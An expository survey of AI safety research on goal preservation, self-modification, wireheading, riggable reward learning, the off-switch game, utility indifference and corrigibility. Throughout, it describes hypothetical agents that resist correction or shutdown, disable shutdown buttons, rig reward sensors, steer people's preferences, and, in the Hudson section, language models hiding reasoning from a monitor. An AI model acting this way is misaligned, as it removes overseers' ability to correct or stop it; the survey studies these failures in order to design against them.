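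A learner can get stuck with a false belief if it learns too much faster from outcomes that support its choices than from outcomes that contradict them. When two options pay out 60 and 40 per cent of the time, and the learner sees both outcomes but always picks the option it rates higher, this can happen once it learns more than 1.5 times as fast from supporting outcomes. At three times as fast, it can settle on estimates of about 0.67 for the worse option and 0.33 for the better one, because it gives too little weight to the outcomes that would correct them.

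These results also depend on the learner seeing what it would have got from the other option. When it sees only the outcome of its own choice, optimism increases reward for some combinations of probabilities and pessimism does for others, so the study does not support a general policy of favouring one's own choices. It still shows that the most accurate update rule may not earn the most reward.

### Where corrections to behaviour come from

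In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski asks how a learner can know which way to change. For predictions, he argues, observation alone provides the answer. But suppose a diner went to the noodle bar and rated the meal 6. Whether they should go there more or less often depends on how good the grill would have been that evening, which they didn't see. The rating may also have been due more to a large lunch than to their choice of restaurant.

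Demski calls this difference the **gradient gap**. A gradient is the direction in which a small change would improve the result. He suggests that learners cross the gap by using a critic's predictions to correct their actions.

An early attempt to do without such a predictor went badly. In the 1970s, the computer scientist John Holland began developing programs made of many small rules that activated one another and paid each other in virtual money. Under a scheme called the bucket brigade, a rule that produced a good result received money and passed some of it to the rule that had activated it, which passed some back in turn. This allowed parasites, rules that collected money without helping to produce the result. For example, a rule for ordering noodles might earn a reward and pay whichever rule had activated it. A rule that activated it at every restaurant could then collect as much as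 one that activated it only when noodles were on the menu. The rules could have avoided this by working out which rules deserved payment, but that is a hard problem for tiny fragments of a program. Some researchers gave up on payments between rules and judged whole sets of rules by their overall results.

A good critic would detect this parasite, because activating another rule at every door doesn't improve the expected future. But the critic is useful only while its predictions are accurate. If the part that chooses actions could also adjust the predictions, it could earn credit by making them more optimistic. For example, a diner who could choose to believe that next week's dinner will be superb would get credit for that choice and learn to repeat it. Demski therefore thinks the predictive part has to be "incorruptible", meaning that only observations can correct it.

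He dislikes this arrangement, partly because it requires two separate learning processes, which he finds inelegant. Practical concerns are also hard to bring into prediction under it, although a mind with limited time should focus on predicting what matters to its goals. He also suspects the arrangement is unstable. An agent that cares only about results may see no point in protecting the accuracy of its beliefs, and if it removes the protection, it may destroy its own ability to learn.

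One reader replied that people can want accurate beliefs because they find them useful, just as a pocket calculator can help them without sharing their goals. On this view, an agent that understands this has a reason to keep the protection. The reader conceded that a sufficiently clever and determined agent could still corrupt its beliefs if it had any influence over them, and thought the aim should be to allow some influence while making outright corruption difficult. Demski largely agreed, and added that it would help if the predictive part had information about what the rest of the agent was doing, since it could then allow for attempts to mislead it.

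Even perfect protection would leave the agent some influence over what it learns, because its actions determine what it observes. The diner who always starts at the bakery has never misjudged an evening, but still keeps taking the worse route.

Other readers pointed to **policy gradient** methods, which can learn to act without predicting value. In a simple version, a diner currently visits the grill and the noodle bar equally often. After each meal, they shift their preference towards the restaurant they just visited by half the reward. The grill gives 8, so eating there shifts the preference 4 towards it. The noodle bar gives 6, so eating there shifts the preference 3 the other way. The average shift is 0.5 towards the grill, the better restaurant, even though half of the shifts are in the wrong direction.

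A prediction makes this much more efficient. If the diner expects an average meal to be worth 7 and counts only the difference, a meal at the grill is 1 above average and shifts the preference 0.5 towards the grill. A meal at the noodle bar is 1 below average and shifts the preference 0.5 away from the noodle bar, which also favours the grill. The average shift is the same as before, but every meal now moves the preference towards the grill, the better choice.

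Demski came to accept policy gradients as a plausible counterexample to the claim that learning to act requires prediction. He already regarded evolution as another, because it directly compares the reproductive success of many genomes. But an animal can't learn this way within its own lifetime, since the method works by letting the less successful die. Policy gradients avoid that problem, but Demski notes that their errors cancel only if the learner meets the same situation repeatedly. The diner can compare the grill and the noodle bar over hundreds of evenings, but few people move to a new city often enough to learn this way whether moving is a good choice.

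## Would an agent that judges by its current goals ever change them?

Rewards can correct an agent's value estimates, but they can't correct its utility function in the same way. An agent that can rewrite its utility function may be able to predict the results, but it still has to use some utility function to score them.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their present utility function from modification. An agent has a strong reason to improve itself, because a change such as a faster search algorithm makes it better at its task for the rest of its existence. But a change of goal lasts just as long, and the later self will work for the new goal at the expense of the old one. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of an arsonist who suggests to a book-loving agent that it adopt the goal of burning books.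 The agent refuses because the result would be terrible by its present goal.

An agent can have reason to reject a new goal even when it isn't the opposite of the old one. In a later essay, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro describes a robot that values only winning at chess. It would resist a change that made it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Gandhi reasoned the same way about the pill, and the argument works for almost any goal.

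### When a new goal serves the old one

Omohundro allows for some exceptions. In the oddest case, an agent's utility function counts the time during which the function stored inside it has the value zero, so the agent does best by overwriting the stored function with zero. An agent might also delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of memory and that it never expects to use.

He credits a more realistic exception to Carl Shulman. Suppose a thief is about to steal parts from the chess robot, which would make it lose ten games. It would lose four more if it retaliated, so a robot that cares only about chess won't retaliate, and the thief knows this. If the robot makes itself value revenge and can prove this to the thief, the thief may stay away. If the theft happens anyway, the robot will lose fourteen games instead of ten. The change is therefore worthwhile by the robot's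 present goal if it reduces the chance of theft from certainty to less than 10/14, or about 71 per cent.

Omohundro also mentions bargains. A system that has run out of money might accept payment to add a marketer's products to its goals, and one facing destruction might agree to new goals that preserve some of the old ones. In both cases the agent uses its current goal to decide whether to change it. The change serves that goal because other people respond to it, as when the noodle-loving friend rewarded the diner for a sincere change of mind.

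### Three ways to score a rewrite

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, by Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter, formalizes Omohundro's argument. At each step, the agent chooses an action and receives an observation. The action consists of what the agent does in the world and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. An agent that wants to stay as it is selects its current policy or utility function.

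The agent can switch to any policy at any time, as long as that policy has a name, such as the text of a computer program. Some policies must lack names, because each policy chooses among named policies, so there are always more policies than names. Real agents have less power over themselves, but if an agent with this much power can be trusted not to misuse it, so can a weaker one. Ordinary Q-learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because it follows a single rule throughout.

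Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps by γ. The most an agent can get is therefore

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

The paper's main example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. It receives a reward for legal moves and for winning, and its utility function equals that reward. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that makes its utility function always return 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and good play earns an average of 0.6 per step. If the agent enters the command, it will make one more good move and then play carelessly, earning an average of 0.1 per step.

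Whether the agent enters the command depends on which utility function it uses to score possible futures and whether it predicts that the command will change how it plays.

| Agent | Scores the future by | Predicts that it will follow | Value of leaving the function alone | Value of rewriting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present policy | 6 | 10 |
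| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The modified policy | 6 | 1.5 |

The **hedonistic agent** enters the command. After the rewrite, every step scores 1, for a total of 1/(1 − γ). No policy can be worth more than that, so the rewrite is optimal. This would hold even if the agent foresaw its careless play, since careless moves would also score 1. Everitt and his co-authors worry most that a hedonistic agent might then care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. But they say it might instead not care whether anyone switches it off.

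The **ignorant agent** has no preference between keeping its policy and changing it, because it predicts all its later moves from its present policy. If two plans involve the same moves in the world but install different policies for later, the agent expects the same games from both and gives them the same score. It may therefore leave itself alone, or it may wreck itself without predicting any loss, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer. Designers who assume that an agent's actions affect only the outside world will typically build an agent like this.

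The **realistic agent** refuses. If it accepted, it would get 0.6 for its next move and only 0.9 × 1 for the careless play after that, for a total of 1.5. By the theorem about realistic agents, if the first policy is optimal by the original utility function, every later policy also acts optimally by that function.

The proof supposes that the agent's current policy is optimal and that the agent considers a successor that would make a bad choice after some observation. The current policy would do at least as well as this successor after every observation, and strictly better after that one. The model gives every observation a nonzero probability, so the successor's average score is strictly lower, and an optimal policy would not choose it. The same reasoning applies to the successor the agent does choose, and to every later successor.

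The agent can still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example by adopting a program that makes the same moves with less computation. The guarantee also covers only the path the agent takes. If the chess agent never opens by advancing the pawn in front of its king's knight, its successor could play nonsense after that opening without anyone finding out.

### Ties and bribes

Hibbard had already proved that an agent never switches policies if it requires a strict gain before switching. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, he defends this requirement by asking why an agent would bother to modify itself for no improvement. The Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite helps, has a similar requirement.

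But with this condition, Hibbard's statement is also true of the ignorant agent, as Everitt and colleagues point out. That agent never sees a strict gain in changing its policy, so it stays as it is under the condition but might change into anything without it. The realistic agent doesn't need the condition. It can break ties in any way, because policies that tie for best in its calculation really are equally good by the original utility function.

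Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied a similar agent in 2011. According to Hibbard, it picks the program with the highest value for the next step, and their paper doesn't specify what it does when programs tie. They also considered environments that can read the agent's program. Hibbard's proof excludes such environments, and so does the theorem about realistic agents, because it assumes that neither the agent's utility nor the world's response depends on the modification itself.

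LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a thought experiment that shows why this assumption matters. Someone offers an agent a larger reward than it could get any other way, on condition that it makes itself able to take only some default action from then on. An agent that maximises utility accepts. This is the right choice by its present goal if the offer is genuine, but if the agent has misunderstood the offer, it gets very little and can no longer do anything about it. Shulman's case of the thief also falls outside the theorem, since the thief's decision depends on what the robot has done to itself.

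### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goal?

Omohundro meant his argument to apply to rational agents of almost any design. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that it doesn't. They accept that rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to its goals, but claim that an agent which abandons a goal never breaks this requirement, because by the time it fails to pursue the goal, it no longer has that goal.

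A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* restates one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she leaves the wall unfinished, but she no longer wants it blue, so she never neglects a goal while she has it. The critic answers that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows that her decision will prevent it.

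The disagreement is about what Marian should count. She should press the button if she counts blue walls, but it makes no difference if she counts how often she fails to pursue a goal she has at the time, because that number is zero either way. One of the paper's authors says in the discussion that an agent could judge the future by its current goal and still treat a failure as irrelevant if it won't have the goal by then. But a realistic agent, by definition, applies its present utility function to every later step, including those after it has changed, so it counts blue walls.

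So the timing problem is no objection to the theorem, but it makes it harder to conclude from rationality alone that an agent of unknown design will keep its goals. The hedonistic agent already casts doubt on that conclusion. The indifference the paper describes is also fragile, because an agent that gets credit for achieving whatever goal it has at the time can gain by switching to an easier one.

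Another participant in the discussion thinks developers will probably build systems that judge the future by their present goals anyway, since both people and current AI systems seem to work this way. The author found this plausible but replied that the argument is narrower than Omohundro's and needs more assumptions.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its original utility function, and they say it is nearly a tautology that realistic agents do well by this measure. If the designers made a mistake in that function, the agent will resist their attempts to fix it. For the same reason, a realistic agent may want to stop learning what its goals should be. It may also rewrite itself to stop exploring, because random trials usually lower expected utility.

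The agent also has to know what its modifications will do. If the chess agent mistook the command for an unusual way of writing a move, the theorem would not apply. Everitt and his co-authors hope to remove this assumption by modelling an agent that learns how its actions change it.

Keeping a utility function also doesn't protect the information that goes into it. The chess agent's function equals the reward it receives. It would refuse to rewrite the function, but it might alter the chess program so that it received the reward for a win after every move. Omohundro describes the same weakness in a robot that tries to maximise a stored count of its victories. The robot can increase the count without winning. He recommends defining utility by what should happen in the world.

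Hibbard tries to do this by having the agent learn a model of its environment and calculate utility from the model. In one of his examples, the agent can see a switch and scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the switch's next position. It can choose to replace its view of the switch with a signal of its own. If it keeps the true view, it can predict the switch on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, for an average score of 0.875. Replacing the view would leave it guessing on every step, for an average of 0.5, so it leaves the view alone. Hibbard gives examples like this but no general proof, and he notes that an agent with a perfect model of a predictable world would have no reason to keep observing it.

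### Small mistakes that grow

The theorem also assumes that the agent starts with an optimal policy, which an agent in a complicated world is unlikely to have. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study an agent that is only nearly optimal. It may choose any action, including any self-modification, whose expected discounted utility is within a small amount ε of the best available.

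Suppose the agent's later policy loses an amount δ, measured from step t onwards. Seen from the first step, discounting shrinks this loss to γ^(t−1) × δ. The agent's first choice can lose at most ε, so

δ ≤ ε / γ^(t−1)

and δ can never be more than 1/(1 − γ), because there is nothing further to lose. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the bound rises about tenfold every 22 steps, from 0.01 to 0.1, then to 1, and then to the maximum of 10.

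An agent can modify itself badly. Suppose that at every step it can take a good action worth 1 or a bad one worth 0, and that it considers a plan in which each policy takes one action and then hands over to the next policy. The first 66 policies take the good action, and every later one takes the bad action. Judged from the first step, this plan is worth only 0.0096 less than the best possible plan, so the agent may adopt it, even though it will get nothing from step 67 onwards.

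Someone who values the future exactly as the agent does has lost less than 0.01 and has little reason to object. But designers often discount the future only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and if they care about what happens at step 67, the result is disastrous for them.

In this example, the agent doesn't need to modify itself, since a fixed policy could also take the good action 66 times and then stop. The comparison with an agent that can't modify itself therefore assumes that such an agent stays within ε of the best in every situation it reaches. Self-modification lets an agent that is nearly optimal now hand control to a later one that isn't.

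Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong information. The table shows the most each kind of agent can lose when γ is 0.9, which makes 10 the maximum. The error ε is 0.01 in every row but measures something different in each.

| What is wrong | Bound on the loss | With ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices fall short of the best by up to ε | ε/γ^(t−1), up to 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at first, 10 from step 67 |
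| The utility function is wrong by up to ε per step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Probabilities are wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | About 1.7 |

The 2 in the second row appears because the agent may overrate a bad option by ε and underrate a good one by ε at the same time. The losses in the second and third rows don't grow with time because these agents act optimally by their own slightly mistaken standards. They make only modifications that are harmless by those standards, so the original mistake doesn't get worse.

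A loss that doesn't grow can still be very large. Suppose the right discount factor is 0.99, which makes the maximum 100, but an impatient agent uses 0.9. The agent then values utility during the first six or seven steps about as much as utility during all later steps. It may give up all the later utility to get the early utility, which loses about 87 of the possible 100 by the right discount factor.

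These are all worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that an agent with such faults need not do this badly. But the growing bound is also an average over what the agent might observe, so an unlucky agent can do much worse. Suppose some observation has a one in a thousand chance of occurring at the first step. The agent could adopt a policy that gets nothing after that observation, and so lose 9 whenever it occurs. The average loss is only 0.009, which is less than ε, so the agent may accept the policy.

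Even with ε at zero, the agent might choose a successor that behaves badly after something the agent considers impossible. Tětek and colleagues therefore say that the 2016 theorem holds with probability 1 but not in every case. Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the agent gives every observation a nonzero probability. For a real agent, the guarantee depends on how well the agent judges what could happen.

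Tětek and colleagues doubt that knowing about its own errors would necessarily make an agent in their model more careful about modifying itself, since its reasoning about those errors is as prone to error as the rest of its reasoning. They leave open whether an agent that could reason more precisely about its own limits than about the world would be more reluctant to modify itself.

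## Can an agent learn its goals while judging by the goals it has?

A realistic agent judges every change by its present goal, so it resists both tampering and correction. Designers who expect to make mistakes might give the agent only a provisional goal and let it learn the rest, but the agent may resist learning.

Suppose a diner has a program that books tables. The program thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the diner wants the grill tonight and a 40 per cent chance that they want the noodle bar, and the diner is about to say which. Its provisional goal is a weighted average of the two possible goals, so it scores a table at the grill at 0.6 and one at the noodle bar at 0.4. If it listens and does as the diner asks, it expects

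0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

If the agent switches off its goal learning before the diner speaks, it will book the grill for certain and get 0.6. According to its current goal, it should switch off the learning, even though listening takes no effort.

Everitt and Hutter (2016) describe the general problem in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that always maximises its latest average of the possible utility functions will disagree with its later selves, so it will try to avoid learning. In the extreme case, it will remove its own ability to learn.

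### Treating the goal as unknown

The program goes wrong by scoring the noodle bar at 0.4 even in the case where the diner has just asked for noodles. Daniel Dewey proposed a way round this in *Learning What to Value* (2011). The designers give the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a rule that assigns each one a probability, given everything the agent has done and observed. The agent then scores each possible future with the probabilities it would have at the end of that future:

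value of a = Σ P(h | a) × [ Σ P(U | h) × U(h) ]

Here h is a complete history of actions and observations, the first sum runs over histories, and the second runs over utility functions. This is **value learning**, a design in which the agent is uncertain about its utility function and treats observations as evidence about it. If the booking program works this way, listening is worth 1, because it will book the right restaurant whatever the diner says, while switching off learning is worth 0.6. Good's theorem about free evidence applies again here, with the goal as the unknown fact.

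In Dewey's formula, the term in brackets assigns one number to each history, so it is a utility function, and the agent never changes it, as *Value learners & wireheading* points out. A new opinion about the goal is therefore only information that the agent judges by a fixed standard, and the agent can accept it for the same reason a diner accepts news about a chef.

Uncertainty of this kind can give an agent a reason to let people switch it off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses the best-known result, the "off-switch game" of Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell. Suppose a robot is considering an action worth 10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot first lets the owner decide whether to switch it off, and the owner always knows which case it is, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

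The result weakens if the owner makes mistakes or the robot is overconfident. If the owner judges correctly with probability q, waiting is worth 10q − 4, which is less than 2 when q is below 0.6. A robot that is 99 per cent sure the action is good will wait only for an owner who is right more than 99 per cent of the time.

The agent also defers only on questions that its designers left open. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes designers who tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and let it learn what satisfies them. The designers assume that if it does something alarming, they can tell it they are dissatisfied. The agent would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist attempts to stop it drugging people. It would learn from a complaint how satisfied people are, but not whether satisfaction was the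 right thing to maximise. The designers would have to change the rule P(U | h), and a value learner has the same reason to protect that rule as a realistic agent has to protect its utility function.

### Scoring plans with the reward box

**Wireheading** means taking control of a reward signal instead of doing what the designers wanted to reward. The name refers to experiments in the 1950s in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through an electrode. They pressed it so eagerly that they forgot to eat and sleep.

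Demski and Garrabrant discuss the machine version in *Robust Delegation*, a chapter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded Agency*. Suppose a cleaning robot has a box inside it that gives one point for each clean room. The robot could clean three rooms, or it could leave them dirty and rewire the box to give 100 points. If it picks the plan that it predicts will get the most points from the box, it will choose rewiring. A stronger lock on the box would make rewiring harder, but the robot would still have a reason to try.

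The robot could instead score each predicted future with the box as it works now. A future with three clean rooms scores 3. A future with dirty rooms and a rewired box scores 0, because the current box counts only clean rooms. Dewey calls this second design an **observation-utility maximiser**. Such an agent can know how to rewire the box but has no reason to do so.

Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. The hard problem arises because nobody knows how to write down a function that scores everything people care about, so the agent has to learn the scoring from people it can influence. Suppose a drug makes people care only about taking it. An agent that correctly identifies human preferences as the source of value might hand out the drug, because the new preferences are easier to satisfy. Demski and Garrabrant want "stable pointers to value", references to what people want that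 give the agent no incentive to tamper with those people.

### Planning around a correction or ignoring it

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) give the box idea a formal treatment in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, which they revised in 2021. They call it current-reward-function optimisation and credit it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who met the problem while designing the Gödel machine. An ordinary learner maximises the sum of

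R(S_t; Θ_t)

where S_t is the state of the world at time t and Θ_t is the reward function in place at that time. At time k, the new design maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) instead, so it scores every later state with the reward function it has now.

This removes the reason to rewire the box. The paper uses a small grid world to show that whether the agent also resists the designers depends on how it predicts its own later actions. In the grid world, the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the agent's reward function initially rewards rocks. A user stands near the agent's starting point and will correct the function if the agent steps on the user's square. The agent can also step on two other squares that flip the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

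| Agent | How it scores a plan | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | By whatever reward function will be in place | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Plans around changes | By its present function, predicting that a changed function would change its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Ignores changes | By its present function, assuming that this function will guide all its later actions | Meets the user and collects diamonds |

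The agent that plans around changes is the same as the realistic agent. It predicts that a corrected successor would stop collecting rocks, so it avoids the user. The agent that ignores changes plans as though it will still collect rocks after the correction. It therefore has nothing to gain from a detour, so it walks past the user, who corrects it, and from then on it acts on the corrected function.

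This is much like the ignorance that could let a chess agent wreck itself without expecting any loss. Here the ignorance is useful because the agent has no preference about what happens to its reward function, but for the same reason it won't protect the function from accidents. It also has no reason to look for the user, so if the user stood a few squares off its route, it would go on collecting rocks. If the correction comes late, the agent will have to drag its rocks back out of the goal area to make room for diamonds.

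Both designs, like the theorem about realistic agents, assume that neither the reward nor the world's response depends on the modification itself. For the agent that plans around changes, Everitt and colleagues also assume that later reward functions carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might alter its reward function just to see how the user reacts.

### Learning that an agent can steer

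A value learner has an advantage over an agent that ignores corrections because it can seek them out. In the grid world, it visits the user as soon as it can if it considers the user trustworthy. But if an agent prefers to learn some values over others, it may try to control which ones it learns.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who will become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent which to aim for and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking gets a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function, while medicine gets 1 under the doctor's.

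A learning process is **riggable** if the agent's policy can change the reward function the agent expects to end up with, averaged over what it might observe. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

A process is uninfluenceable if the agent is only finding out a fact that its actions can't change, and **influenceable** otherwise. For example, if a child doesn't know what their parents think but the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals a fact about the family, so the process is uninfluenceable.

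Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The process isn't riggable, because the two answers are equally likely whichever parent the child asks. But it is influenceable, because if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", no fact settles which goal is right until the child chooses whom to ask.

That can matter even if the agent can't shift the odds. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it will want the other side to win. The agent is still equally likely to end up wanting white or black to win, so the process is unriggable. It swaps the goals anyway, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

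The paper proves that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds in a weaker sense, that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward functions, as long as one can describe the possible environments in enough detail. In the case of the independent parents, write B for the banker's reward function and D for the doctor's. Suppose the right function is 1.5B − 0.5D if both parents would say "banker", 1.5D − 0.5B if both would say "doctor", and 0.5B + 0.5D if they would disagree. A child who hears "banker" from one parent doesn't know what the other would say, and so averages the first and last of these:

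½ × (1.5B − 0.5D) + ½ × (0.5B + 0.5D) = B

The child ends up with the same goal as before, but can now regard it as an estimate of something that asking doesn't affect. But the chess agent's process has an uninfluenceable counterpart too, and an agent with that process would also lose on purpose. So an agent can learn a goal that its designers never intended, even if its process consists entirely of learning facts.

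A riggable process can even lead an agent to sacrifice reward with certainty, by every reward function it might learn. Suppose that asking the mother, who says "banker", now carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available to a doctor. Yet asking the father would have scored higher by both the banker's function (10 against 9) and the doctor's (1 against 0). Armstrong and his co-authors prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward in this way.

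They also trained agents in a grid world where the agent could collect money or a stethoscope, or visit a parent, and lost 0.1 each turn. They treated the mother's answer as the correct goal. The table compares an ordinary learner with a "counterfactual" one, which pursues the goal it would have learned by going straight to the mother.

| What the agent believes about the parents | Ordinary learner's behaviour | Its score by its own goal | Its score by the correct goal | Counterfactual learner's score |
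|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the agent crosses the grid to get an answer it already knows, because "banker" becomes its official goal only after the visit. In the second row, the agent avoids new information as the booking program did, even though this agent is designed to learn. Until it asks, it gives both careers equal weight, so it values the money at 0.5 × 10. It asks neither parent because it can predict that either would say "doctor".

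The counterfactual learner avoids these faults because nothing it does can change what it would have learned under a fixed default policy. Armstrong et al. compare it to an agent told to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that message about what the person would have written.

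However, Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent may ignore a correction the user wouldn't have made under the default policy, perhaps one prompted by something the agent has just done. Armstrong's group concedes that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who wants an unriggable one has to settle a great deal in advance. That is a serious limitation, since designers turn to goal learning because they can't settle everything in advance.

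Everitt and Hutter try restricting the agent's actions instead. Their chess agent believes that its goal is probably to avoid losing (probability 2/3) but may be to lose (1/3). If it loses on purpose and rigs its reward sensor to report success, its learning rule treats the report as proof that losing was the goal, so the plan gets the maximum score of 1. Everitt and Hutter allow only actions after which the reward the agent expects to observe matches the reward implied by its current beliefs about its goal. This rules out the plan, because the agent is certain that the rigged sensor will report success but believes there is only a 1/3 chance that losing is its goal.

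The restriction implies that the agent's probabilities for its possible goals must stay the same on average, which is the averaging condition for learning applied to goals. Losing then scores 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers a neutral position worth 0. Everitt and Hutter prove this only for an agent that takes one action and receives one reward.

### Making the agent indifferent

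An agent doesn't have to want a correction if it doesn't care whether one happens. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) considers an AI with a human standing by to blow it up with a detonator. The AI would ordinarily have reason to take control of the detonator, so Armstrong looked for a way to make it indifferent to the explosion.

Soares and colleagues study a milder version with a shutdown button. Suppose a robot expects a value of 10 from carrying on with its work, and there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will press the button. If shutting down is worth 4, the robot expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, so it would give up as much as 1.8 to disable the button. If the designers make shutting down worth 15, the robot has a reason to get someone to press the button, possibly by doing something alarming.

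Utility indifference adds a correction that keeps the two cases equal. The robot uses its normal utility function if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it uses a function that rewards shutting down, plus

f(a) = E(normal utility | no press, a) − E(shutdown utility | press, a)

where a is what the robot did beforehand. In the example f is 10 − 4 = 6, so the robot expects 10 either way. It will shut down when told to, and it won't give up anything to change the chance of a press.

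Soares and colleagues prove that, until someone presses the button, the robot acts exactly as though nobody will. One problem is that it won't prepare for the button being pressed. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machines stop when somebody presses the button would take an extra minute. It won't spend the minute, however dangerous the machines are, because it plans as if the feature will never be needed.

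The robot can also try to "manage the news". Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the toss scores 5 on average. But the robot could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Assuming the button isn't pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so building the arm scores 10. A robot that couldn't reach its own button might instead commit to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press it.

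The paper suggests that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the problem with the coin, but would probably be harder to work out. An agent can't act exactly like a normal maximiser before shutdown and also put effort into preserving its shutdown behaviour. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reports the more general result that no agent that maximises a single stream of reward can meet all five conditions in *Corrigibility* across a broad class of environments, including ones where the agent can rewire its own reward.

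Hudson (2025) offers a more constructive reply in *Corrigibility Transformation*. He first lets the agent refuse any update at no loss, so it has no reason to put effort into preventing one. He then scores each action as though the agent had refused, whether or not it does, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting. The agent receives this score when it chooses the action and gives no weight to anything later, so it gains nothing by preserving its goal.

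Suppose a robot can go straight to a target or make a detour to disable a shutdown signal. Under its original goal, the direct route is worth 10 if the robot refuses to shut down and 5 if it accepts, while the detour is worth 9 either way. Under Hudson's scoring, the direct route is worth 10 with refusal and 10 + δ with acceptance, while the detour is worth at most 9 + δ. The robot therefore goes straight to the target and accepts any order to stop. The coin trick also fails because the score is calculated as if the robot refuses to shut down, so pressing the button after tails doesn't let it avoid the consequences of tails.

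Hudson proves that his method works for any goal that doesn't include its own survival, with no loss of performance, and extends it to agents that build other agents. In his experiments, a prompt based on the idea made language models much less likely to disguise their written reasoning from a monitor that could shut them down. But the method relies on designers making every way of blocking an update take at least a little effort, because the agent has no reason to avoid one that takes none.

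People also disagree about whether the agent should ever cause its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues wanted it never to do so. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops this condition, on the grounds that an agent should perhaps encourage people to stop it if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. *The Veto Variable* (September 2026) still counts stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem.

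### Reward as an editor

All these designs assume that it is clear which part of the agent holds its goal, but in an ordinary reinforcement learner it isn't. An online exchange between Demski and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes illustrates this. They discussed an agent that imagines several courses of action and picks one using its learned value estimates. Demski was uneasy that such an agent has to learn what its reward function will do, when an observation-utility maximiser can run its plans through the function directly.

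Byrnes replied that the value estimates themselves serve as the utility function, though a messier one. In his account, the reward function occasionally edits them from outside. If the agent does something terrible, the editing process identifies whatever motivated the action and makes that less attractive in future. Such an agent will wirehead only if its value estimates come to rate wireheading highly, much as some people are hedonists and others aren't. Byrnes accepted that the agent might also have an incentive to subvert the editing process.

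Demski found this reasonable but called the situation "a big mess", because it is hard to see what evidence would rule out wireheading as the goal the agent should learn. For example, a robot that gets a point for every clean room has the same history of rewards whether it has come to value clean rooms or points. Demski also doubted that reward should be the only kind of feedback.

They then discussed what would make such value estimates safe. Demski suggested that the estimates should predict the true values reliably, which means being right on average and never catastrophically wrong. Byrnes thought a weaker condition might be enough. An agent that does nothing whenever its best option has a negative value could have quite strange values and still be safe, provided that it gives every catastrophic action a negative value and never modifies itself in a way that undermines this.

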